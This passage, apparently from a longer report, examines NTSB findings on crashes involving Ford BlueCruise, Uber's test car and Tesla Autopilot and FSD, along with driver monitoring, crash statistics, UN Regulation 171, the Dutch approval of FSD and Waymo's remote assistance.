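| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. (The 0.4-second maximum given in the NTSB report is the length of his longest single look.) Each look restarted the count, so he got no further warning. The software recorded him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The camera took one picture of him, two seconds before impact. His left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, probably because he was looking down at the screen.

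The monitor did what Ford had designed it to do. None of his last looks at the screen lasted more than two seconds, the longest that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends in its guidelines for in-car displays. The problem was that his looks at the road were too short to be much use. During the 0.4-second look that began 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda's image would have grown by only about an eighth, and that growth was his main clue that the car was not moving.

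People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which half of the clips contained an obvious road hazard, and people could spot it in a clip lasting less than half a second. In a 2022 experiment by Anna Kosovicheva and colleagues, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards. Stopped cars on an open motorway at night are much rarer than the hazards in that experiment.

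His failure to react to the second warning is harder to explain, but unlike the takeover request in a Level 3 car, an attention warning means that the driver has looked away for too long, and there is usually no hazard ahead when he looks up. This driver had received the same warning 21 seconds earlier, and nothing had happened.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both men died. The Mach-E was going 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Its sensors detected the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale from zero to five.

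The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired, and cannabis may have impaired her further. She was also probably using a phone. The monitor recorded her gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but its picture shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

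The crash had so many other causes that it is weak evidence of how BlueCruise affects ordinary drivers. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds to see the Elantra instead of about five, unless the car ahead, which swerved around it, had blocked her view. A sober driver might have avoided the crash even at 72 mph.

The investigators' reconstruction is better evidence because it does not depend on her condition. They put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect an object between his eyes and the road.

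### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position contributed. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard, which may be why he had stopped there. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, and the distraction again stemmed from overreliance. Her speed contributed, and so did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Even with that feature on, a driver could set the car to go 20 mph over the limit.

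The NTSB criticised the driver monitor at length in its findings but did not mention it in either statement of cause. The omission is defensible for San Antonio, because two warnings had failed to make the driver look up for long enough and nobody can know whether a third would have worked.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, including top speeds that match what the system can handle |
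| NHTSA | Rules requiring better driver monitors, records of how the automation was working, and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash |
| Ford | Monitors that add up short looks away, recognise a phone held in the line of sight and warn at suitable intervals; emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is on; tighter limits on speeding |

The NTSB cannot compel any of them to act, and its requests to Ford cover only new cars. It had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop standards for driver monitors. NHTSA has since done research but has not set a standard.

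A separate US rule may do more to reduce the harm from crashes like these. From September 2029, most new cars must have emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the braking must activate but need not prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated an example in which a car travelling at 74 mph starts braking at the distance a car travelling at 62 mph would need to stop. The faster car would still hit the stationary vehicle, but at about 39 mph, which would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Like the redesign of the 737 MAX, emergency braking helps even when the human supervisor does nothing.

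### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Two crashes cannot show whether Level 2 makes driving more or less dangerous overall. The main comparison the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. She compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, she found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation, and concluded that the technology was mainly a convenience. Other research has found that crash-avoidance features do reduce crashes, so a carmaker should not credit that benefit to automated steering.

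Her result does not rule out a modest effect in either direction, because it compares cars with and without the system, regardless of whether it was on. Suppose that drivers use it for 10% of their miles and it prevents 30% of the crashes they would otherwise have in those miles. If crashes are equally likely on every mile, the total falls by only 3%, which a study could easily miss. A 30% increase in crashes during those miles would be just as hard to detect. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed. In March 2026 the NTSB still described the safety benefits of Level 2 as questionable.

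US crash reports may not settle the matter. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the event. A crash must be reported if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and Ford had filed 35.

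Tesla's cars are not necessarily 70 times as dangerous as Ford's. A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, so a company that detects more of its crashes will tend to have a worse record. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

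Researchers would need to divide even a complete count by the miles driven with the system on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report those miles, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the request, judging that it had not been acceptably met. Researchers would also need a fair comparison with manual driving, since hands-free systems work mainly on motorways, where drivers crash less per mile even without them. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring crash recorders to store more data about automation. The European Union already requires recorders in new cars to capture the state of their safety systems.

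### Do warnings keep drivers attentive?

In the short term, drivers generally comply with warnings. In Philadelphia, the driver was looking at the road again three seconds after her warning. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise twice switched to the mode that requires hands on the wheel, and both times the driver took hold of it within two seconds. But a gaze warning gets drivers to move their eyes, and both drivers crashed within half a minute of doing so.

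Evidence of lasting change is weaker. The NTSB describes a 2025 field study by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues in which a hands-on system warned drivers on average once every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at motorway speed, to hold the wheel. Some may have been holding it too lightly for the sensor, but drivers who need a warning every three minutes have not learned to keep their hands on the wheel. In other field studies, drivers handled their phones more and looked away from the road for longer with Level 2 on than when driving manually. They did both even more with newer systems that could steer for longer without a break.

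Ford's strongest measure, braking the car, applies only when a driver keeps ignoring a warning. That helps if the driver has fallen asleep, but neither driver in these crashes triggered it, because a quick glance was enough to cancel the warning. A lockout that switched off hands-free driving after several warnings in one trip could stop drivers who keep cancelling them, such as the one in San Antonio, who had two in 21 seconds. The field studies that the NTSB describes did not test lockouts, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

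Independent testers have set stricter criteria than Ford. The table compares the driver monitor in the crashed cars with what Euro NCAP, Europe's main car-safety rating programme, requires for its top ratings.

| | Ford's monitor | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 s within 30 s |
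| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated looks |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The IIHS began rating Level 2 safeguards in 2024. Its testers check how accurately the system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether someone can fool it by hanging a weight on the wheel. According to the NTSB, both the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, but doing better than competitors is poor evidence that a driver monitor is good enough.

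#### Drivers who adapt, and drivers who get annoyed

Sceptics of monitoring point out that people learn to avoid the camera's warnings instead of watching the road. The NTSB thought the Philadelphia driver had probably held her phone where she did for this reason. Stricter rules will not end this. Under the Euro NCAP criteria, a driver could look at his phone three times for 2.9 seconds each, with two very brief glances up in between, then watch the road for two seconds and start again, which would have him looking away 78% of the time. The highest phone position in Euro NCAP's test is just below the view through the windscreen, so a monitor could pass and still miss a phone held directly in the driver's line of sight to the road.

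But the stricter rule takes more effort to cheat. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds about every 11 seconds, and a look that long is far more likely to reveal a stopped car than one of 0.2 seconds. Designers cannot force a driver to think about the road, but they can make the easiest way to avoid warnings closer to actual supervision.

Frequent warnings are also a nuisance, and as Parasuraman and Riley found with alarms, people come to ignore those that are usually unnecessary. A three-second limit will produce more warnings than a five-second one, including some for drivers who have good reason to check a side window. For Level 2, the annoyance seems acceptable, because Cicchino's results suggest that a driver who tires of the warnings and switches BlueCruise off loses some convenience but little or no safety. Annoyance is a stronger objection to monitors that also work during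 manual driving, because a driver can't escape them by taking over.

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Some hands-on systems let drivers steer along with the automation, and hold the lane less precisely as a result. Research cited by the NTSB found that this kept drivers more engaged, partly because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. This resembles Bainbridge's advice that automation should make its failures obvious, but it cannot work when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

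### Europe and Japan require monitors

The EU has required advanced distraction warnings in new car models since 2024. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reported in July that the requirement now covers all new cars sold there. It applies during both manual driving and partial automation. The UK government has confirmed that it will require similar warnings, according to *UK mandates advanced vehicle safety technologies in major road safety milestone*, an announcement by Seeing Machines, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

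Japan plans to follow more slowly. Its transport ministry, MLIT, proposed in *ドライバーモニタリングシステムについて* (2026) to require monitors in new models from September 2031 and in models already in production from September 2033. The plan builds on two UN regulations adopted in March 2026, one on drowsiness and one on distraction. Because countries are still discussing how to strengthen these regulations, Japan would also accept monitors that meet an alternative standard based on its own design guidelines.

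Japan's planned rule would limit looking away from the road to six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require In-Car Systems That Detect Distracted, Drowsy Drivers*. In the San Antonio crash, a 3.5-second limit would have triggered both warnings at least 1.5 seconds sooner, giving the driver 50 more metres to respond after the second one. It would not have triggered another warning in the last five seconds before impact, because he never looked away for more than 1.6 seconds at a time.

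## People supervising learned driving software: Uber's test car and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The drivers in the BlueCruise crashes were private owners with no special training. Uber, by contrast, paid people to supervise its test cars, trained them for at least three weeks, and required them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact. This account draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

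### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own radar, cameras, software and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

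| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
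| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed, so each change erased the record of her movement. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would continue along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

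With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in this situation, because it was worried about violent braking after false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car still could not avoid Herzberg within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 mph.

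Removing the one-second suppression of braking would have helped only modestly on its own, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within those limits, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22 mph, which she would have been much more likely to survive. To stop in time under the original limits, the car needed to start braking about a second earlier, a little over two seconds before impact.

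A trained classifier can be expected to occasionally mistake a person pushing a bicycle for something else. But a reviewer reading the design could have found the decisions to discard the pedestrian's past positions and to leave out jaywalking. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training covered them. The company therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it.

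### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console, streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down for the last time 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

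She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still avoid the crash. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Watching a show goes well beyond the gradual loss of attention in the 1993 experiments, but the conditions were similar. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

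Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object if the driver used a phone.

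Uber had a camera pointing at each operator but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber checked so rarely and usually after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

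The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in March 2019; the company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was responsible for watching a show at work, but Uber had removed the other protections that might have made her inattention less dangerous. Prosecuting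 only the operator gives a company little reason to keep such protections.

### What a safety driver hides

A safety driver protects the public while engineers improve the software, but also makes the software harder to evaluate. When the driver takes over, the car records what the driver did, but nobody sees what the software would have done next.

In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. If left in control, the software might have braked and avoided both vehicles, or it might have hit the oncoming one head-on. The crash counts against the test programme either way, but it is not evidence that the software was at fault.

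Crash rates have the same weakness. Suppose two fleets each have one crash per million miles. In the first, the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of these errors. In the second, it makes one every 100,000 miles and drivers catch 90%. Without the drivers, crashes would be 100 times as common in the first fleet and 10 times as common in the second.

The number of takeovers is an unreliable measure of how well the software drives. California requires companies that test automated cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver or the system ends automated driving, and people have often used these figures to rank the companies. The software looks worse with a cautious driver, who takes over in situations it would have handled, and better with a slow or distracted driver, who takes over less often. A company can also improve its figure by choosing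 easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Developers use simulation to try to find out what would have happened without a takeover. They take the sensor recording from before the takeover, remove the driver's action and let the software continue. If the simulated car hits something, they count the takeover as having prevented a collision. Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo used this method in a 2020 paper on 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, mostly with safety drivers. They reported 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation, so a count of real collisions would have missed more than half.

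The method works best for the first moments after a takeover. The recording shows other people responding to what the safety driver did, such as a cyclist who relaxes when the car slows down. If the simulated car keeps going, the cyclist might stop or swerve, so developers need a model of how people behave. The sensor data also becomes less useful as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, because its cameras would have seen the scene from a different position. Developers then have to generate new images or skip the perception software and give the simulated car the position of each object. Skipping perception would have been a serious omission in Tempe, because the failure there began with the classification.

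Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement to find out what its disabled emergency braking would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results depend heavily on Volvo's assumptions that the sensors were perfect and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. The simulated car avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk clear, but Herzberg actually looked towards the car about a second before impact and might have stopped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by driving the same model of car at a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

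Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But Uber's engineers had by then had six months to study the crash, so this one success is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. A convincing test would use recorded events that the engineers had not seen while changing the software. Even that test would miss errors that neither the driver nor the software noticed, unless someone searched the recordings for them.

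### How Tesla's software changed while the driver's role stayed the same

Tesla's customers supervise its driving software, and they receive no training comparable to Uber's. The company introduced Autopilot in 2015 to steer and control speed, mainly on motorways. In 2020 it began letting some owners try Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles junctions and traffic lights. Despite the name, FSD in customers' cars is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

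In early versions of Full Self-Driving, trained networks picked out lanes, vehicles and signs from the camera images, and code written by engineers made many of the driving decisions. Version 12, which reached ordinary owners in early 2024, replaced this system on city streets with a network trained to turn camera images into driving commands. Tesla said the new network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, and the company later extended the approach to motorways. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised Officially Approved in the Netherlands* (2026), Tesla has trained the system on billions of kilometres of driving.

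In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because FSD could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Engineers had written this behaviour as a feature, so they could switch it off and check that it had gone. If a network learns rolling stops from human drivers, who often make them, engineers have to change the training examples instead and retest the car on many kinds of road.

Both designs count as Level 2, but the change affects the driver's job. A driver can prepare for a known weakness, such as roundabouts. But if a network has handled a roundabout well 50 times, the driver has little warning that it will misjudge the next one.

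### From the first Autopilot deaths to the 2026 investigations

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Less than a week after the Tempe crash, another driver died in Mountain View, California, when his car steered out of its lane and hit a barrier while a game was running on his phone. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to several of these crashes, including Williston.

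In a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla went under a lorry about ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot. Ten seconds is far too short for attention to fade as it did in Mackworth's experiments. If the driver was relying on the car to watch for crossing traffic, he had probably come to expect that on earlier trips.

In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to better ensure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) recounts. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. When NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024, it linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a review of the recall, partly because cars with the update were still crashing. NHTSA questioned why some changes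 required the owner's consent and why owners could reverse them.

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo and the driver 67% responsible. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached down for a phone he had dropped when his car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle with her boyfriend, and seriously injured him. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, and Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

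The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver admits a mistake. It is weak evidence about the safety of current software, because the jury judged one crash involving a 2019 version of Autopilot and how Tesla had designed and marketed it.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in about 2.9 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. Some reports described cars driving through red lights and into the wrong lane. The agency said FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws", according to Claims Journal. These cases differ from the early Autopilot deaths, in most of which the car failed to react to something in its way. A driver who expects the car to wait at a red light may have only a second or two to realise it is moving off.

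In September 2026, Claims Journal reported no outcome of that investigation. NHTSA had escalated a separate investigation in March, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. A member of Congress also asked the agency what it was doing about misuse, citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that some drivers can defeat or outlast the monitoring, but they don't show how common this is.

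Two reports from 2026 show how hard it is to assign responsibility after a fatal crash. In July, the NTSB established that the driver had overridden the software, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). An override may be the driver's mistake or a late attempt to correct the car's. As in Key Largo, a driver can also override one control while the automation keeps operating another. Investigators therefore need to know which control the driver used, when, and what the software was doing just before.

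In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD had reportedly been on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the software's role. The US reporting rule also covers systems that were on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a report alone does not prove that the automation was driving at impact.

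### Tesla's safety figures

Autopilot appears to have a large safety benefit in Tesla's own figures. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one every 702,000 miles. It has since published similar comparisons for FSD.

Critics object mainly to the comparison groups. American cars are on average more than 12 years old and often lack emergency braking, so comparing them with Teslas measures much more than the effect of Autopilot. The comparison with other Teslas is fairer, but people have used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile anyway.

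A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 800,000 miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If drivers without Autopilot drive a quarter of their miles on motorways, they will crash once every million miles. If drivers with Autopilot drive 95% of their miles there, they will crash once every 3.3 million. Autopilot would appear to make driving more than three times as safe, even though it prevented no crashes.

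Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages, and the apparent advantage of Autopilot disappeared. He had to combine Tesla's summaries with data from other studies, so his result is also uncertain. The result is a good reason to doubt the size of the benefit Tesla claims, but it does not show that Autopilot is dangerous. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of crashes and miles driven on each type of road.

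Even with better comparison groups, the figures would still measure the car and its supervising owner together, and owners presumably take over when the car is about to do something dangerous. They may also switch the system off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, which moves some of the hardest miles into the group without automation.

### UN Regulation 171

In Europe, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a system like FSD, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars and regulators investigate afterwards. The main rules for Level 2 systems are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force in September 2024 and calls them driver control assistance systems.

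The driver remains responsible for controlling the car at all times, which makes up for some limits of the software. For example, the regulation allows for systems that cannot follow every country's traffic rules perfectly, because the driver stays involved. It also separates what a system "shall" do from what it "shall aim to" do. Avoiding a collision that the system has detected is in the second group, because no manufacturer could guarantee it.

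The weakness of this arrangement, according to the introduction, is that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it and supervise less. Manufacturers must therefore monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. A driver who looks away must get a warning within 5 seconds and a stronger one within 3 more. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to stop itself within another 10. The whole sequence can take 18 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 250 metres.

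A look at the road can count as renewed attention after 0.2 seconds, the same threshold Ford's monitor uses. UNECE requires manufacturers to address repeated short looks away but lets them choose the method. It also acknowledges that monitors cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

The regulation also requires "controllability", meaning that the driver must be able to deal safely with anything the system does, including when it fails. The manufacturer has to take the driver's reaction time into account, "as relevant to the situation", but the general requirement doesn't specify a time in seconds. A manufacturer could therefore be too optimistic about drivers, as Boeing was about its pilots. Controllability is harder to ensure with a learned system, because the manufacturer has to predict what the driver might need to correct.

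Some of the requirements would have helped in Tempe. A car must have emergency braking, and the assistance system may not switch it off. Manufacturers must also identify the system's limits and justify to the authority why any limit the system cannot detect does not make it unsafe.

### The Dutch approval

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) (Supervised). The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval under Regulation 171 involved more than 400 requirements.

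The original regulation requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and leaves its sections on hands-free driving to be filled in later. The United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments. The version of FSD that RDW approved allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel if they can take over immediately. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that the Dutch approval is provisional and national, and that it started an EU procedure for new technologies. Other member states can accept the approval or wait for a joint decision.

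RDW examined FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in the Dutch parliament, reports more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe, and compared test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas without it. Its own specialists checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the data.

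This is a more suitable comparison than the American average, and RDW did not simply accept the manufacturer's figures. But the cars using FSD were test vehicles, and RDW does not say who drove them. If trained staff did, they probably supervised more carefully than ordinary owners will, which would make FSD look safer than it will be in service. RDW has also withheld some of the evidence as commercially sensitive. Serious crashes are so rare that 1.8 million kilometres would include very few, with or without FSD.

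The authority's safety claim depends heavily on the driver. When it announced the approval, RDW said that continuous strict monitoring of the driver made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it gave the same reason for a weaker claim, that FSD was "at least as safe". It did not say in either statement that the software could drive safely alone. It also warned that the European and American versions are not comparable, so crashes in the United States and Tesla's favourable figures are only indirect evidence about the European version.

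According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but it averages only about 600 kilometres per car. Most owners were still getting used to the system, and the complacency that the regulation warns about may take much longer to develop. RDW has made Tesla report every month instead of every year, which should help the agency notice a decline. The reports would be even more informative if they showed how drivers' attention changes as they gain experience.

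Other governments objected more to the name and the speed settings than to the monitoring. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany called "Full Self-Driving" misleading. In October, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old name in the United States. Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) notes that the change followed years of criticism. RDW has approved the new name for the car's display and manual. Regulation 171 advises manufacturers not to market a system with terms that national authorities consider misleading. A more accurate name may help new buyers, but it is unlikely to have much effect on owners whose trust comes from months of smooth driving.

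The speed setting is a more direct safety problem. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. According to Afonso (2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), RDW approved Tesla's request in November to cut this to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old setting allowed 75 km/h, at which a car needs 2.25 times the braking distance it needs at 50 km/h. The new setting allows 55 km/h, at which the braking distance is about a fifth longer than at 50 km/h.

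The margin will also return to zero each time the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). This change brings the system closer to the original text of Regulation 171, which says a system must not let the driver set a default margin above the speed limit. The 50% setting does not seem to have complied with that rule, unless the exemption for new technologies covered it. The higher margin also left the driver, on whose supervision the approval depends, less time to correct any mistake.

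凤凰网 reports that ten EU countries had accepted the system by early November, and that Germany had said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the name and capped the margin at 10%. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing 65% of the EU's population. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group that had also criticised the speed setting.

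## One operator for many vehicles: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Unlike cars using Tesla's supervised system, Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 people were on duty to help its 3,000 cars. These workers usually answer a car's request within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many cars requested help at about the same time, and some blocked junctions while they waited.

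### Driving, advising and monitoring from a distance

A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a data link, using video from the car's cameras. A remote assistant only answers a question from the car's software or suggests a path, and the software decides whether and how to act on the response. A fleet monitor watches many vehicles for signs of trouble and may notice a problem before any car requests help.

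In early 2026 seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its staff can advise a lorry but cannot drive it. Tesla wrote that its staff can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are too busy.

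Waymo's assistants do not watch any car continuously. Each one answers a request, returns to a common pool and gets the next request, which may come from a different city. This uses staff efficiently, because any free person with the right training can help any car. But the assistant has not seen the previous minute of the trip and has to work out the scene from scratch.

An experiment published in 2017 by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter gives some idea of how long that takes. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the final scene. People placed the other cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. An assistant who only has to say whether a traffic light is dark needs much less time, but one who has to judge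 a gap in traffic may need the full 20 seconds.

The companies' main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. This works when the advice conflicts with something the sensors detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It works less well when the car needs help interpreting the scene, because the software has no better answer to check the advice against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

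### The blackout

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

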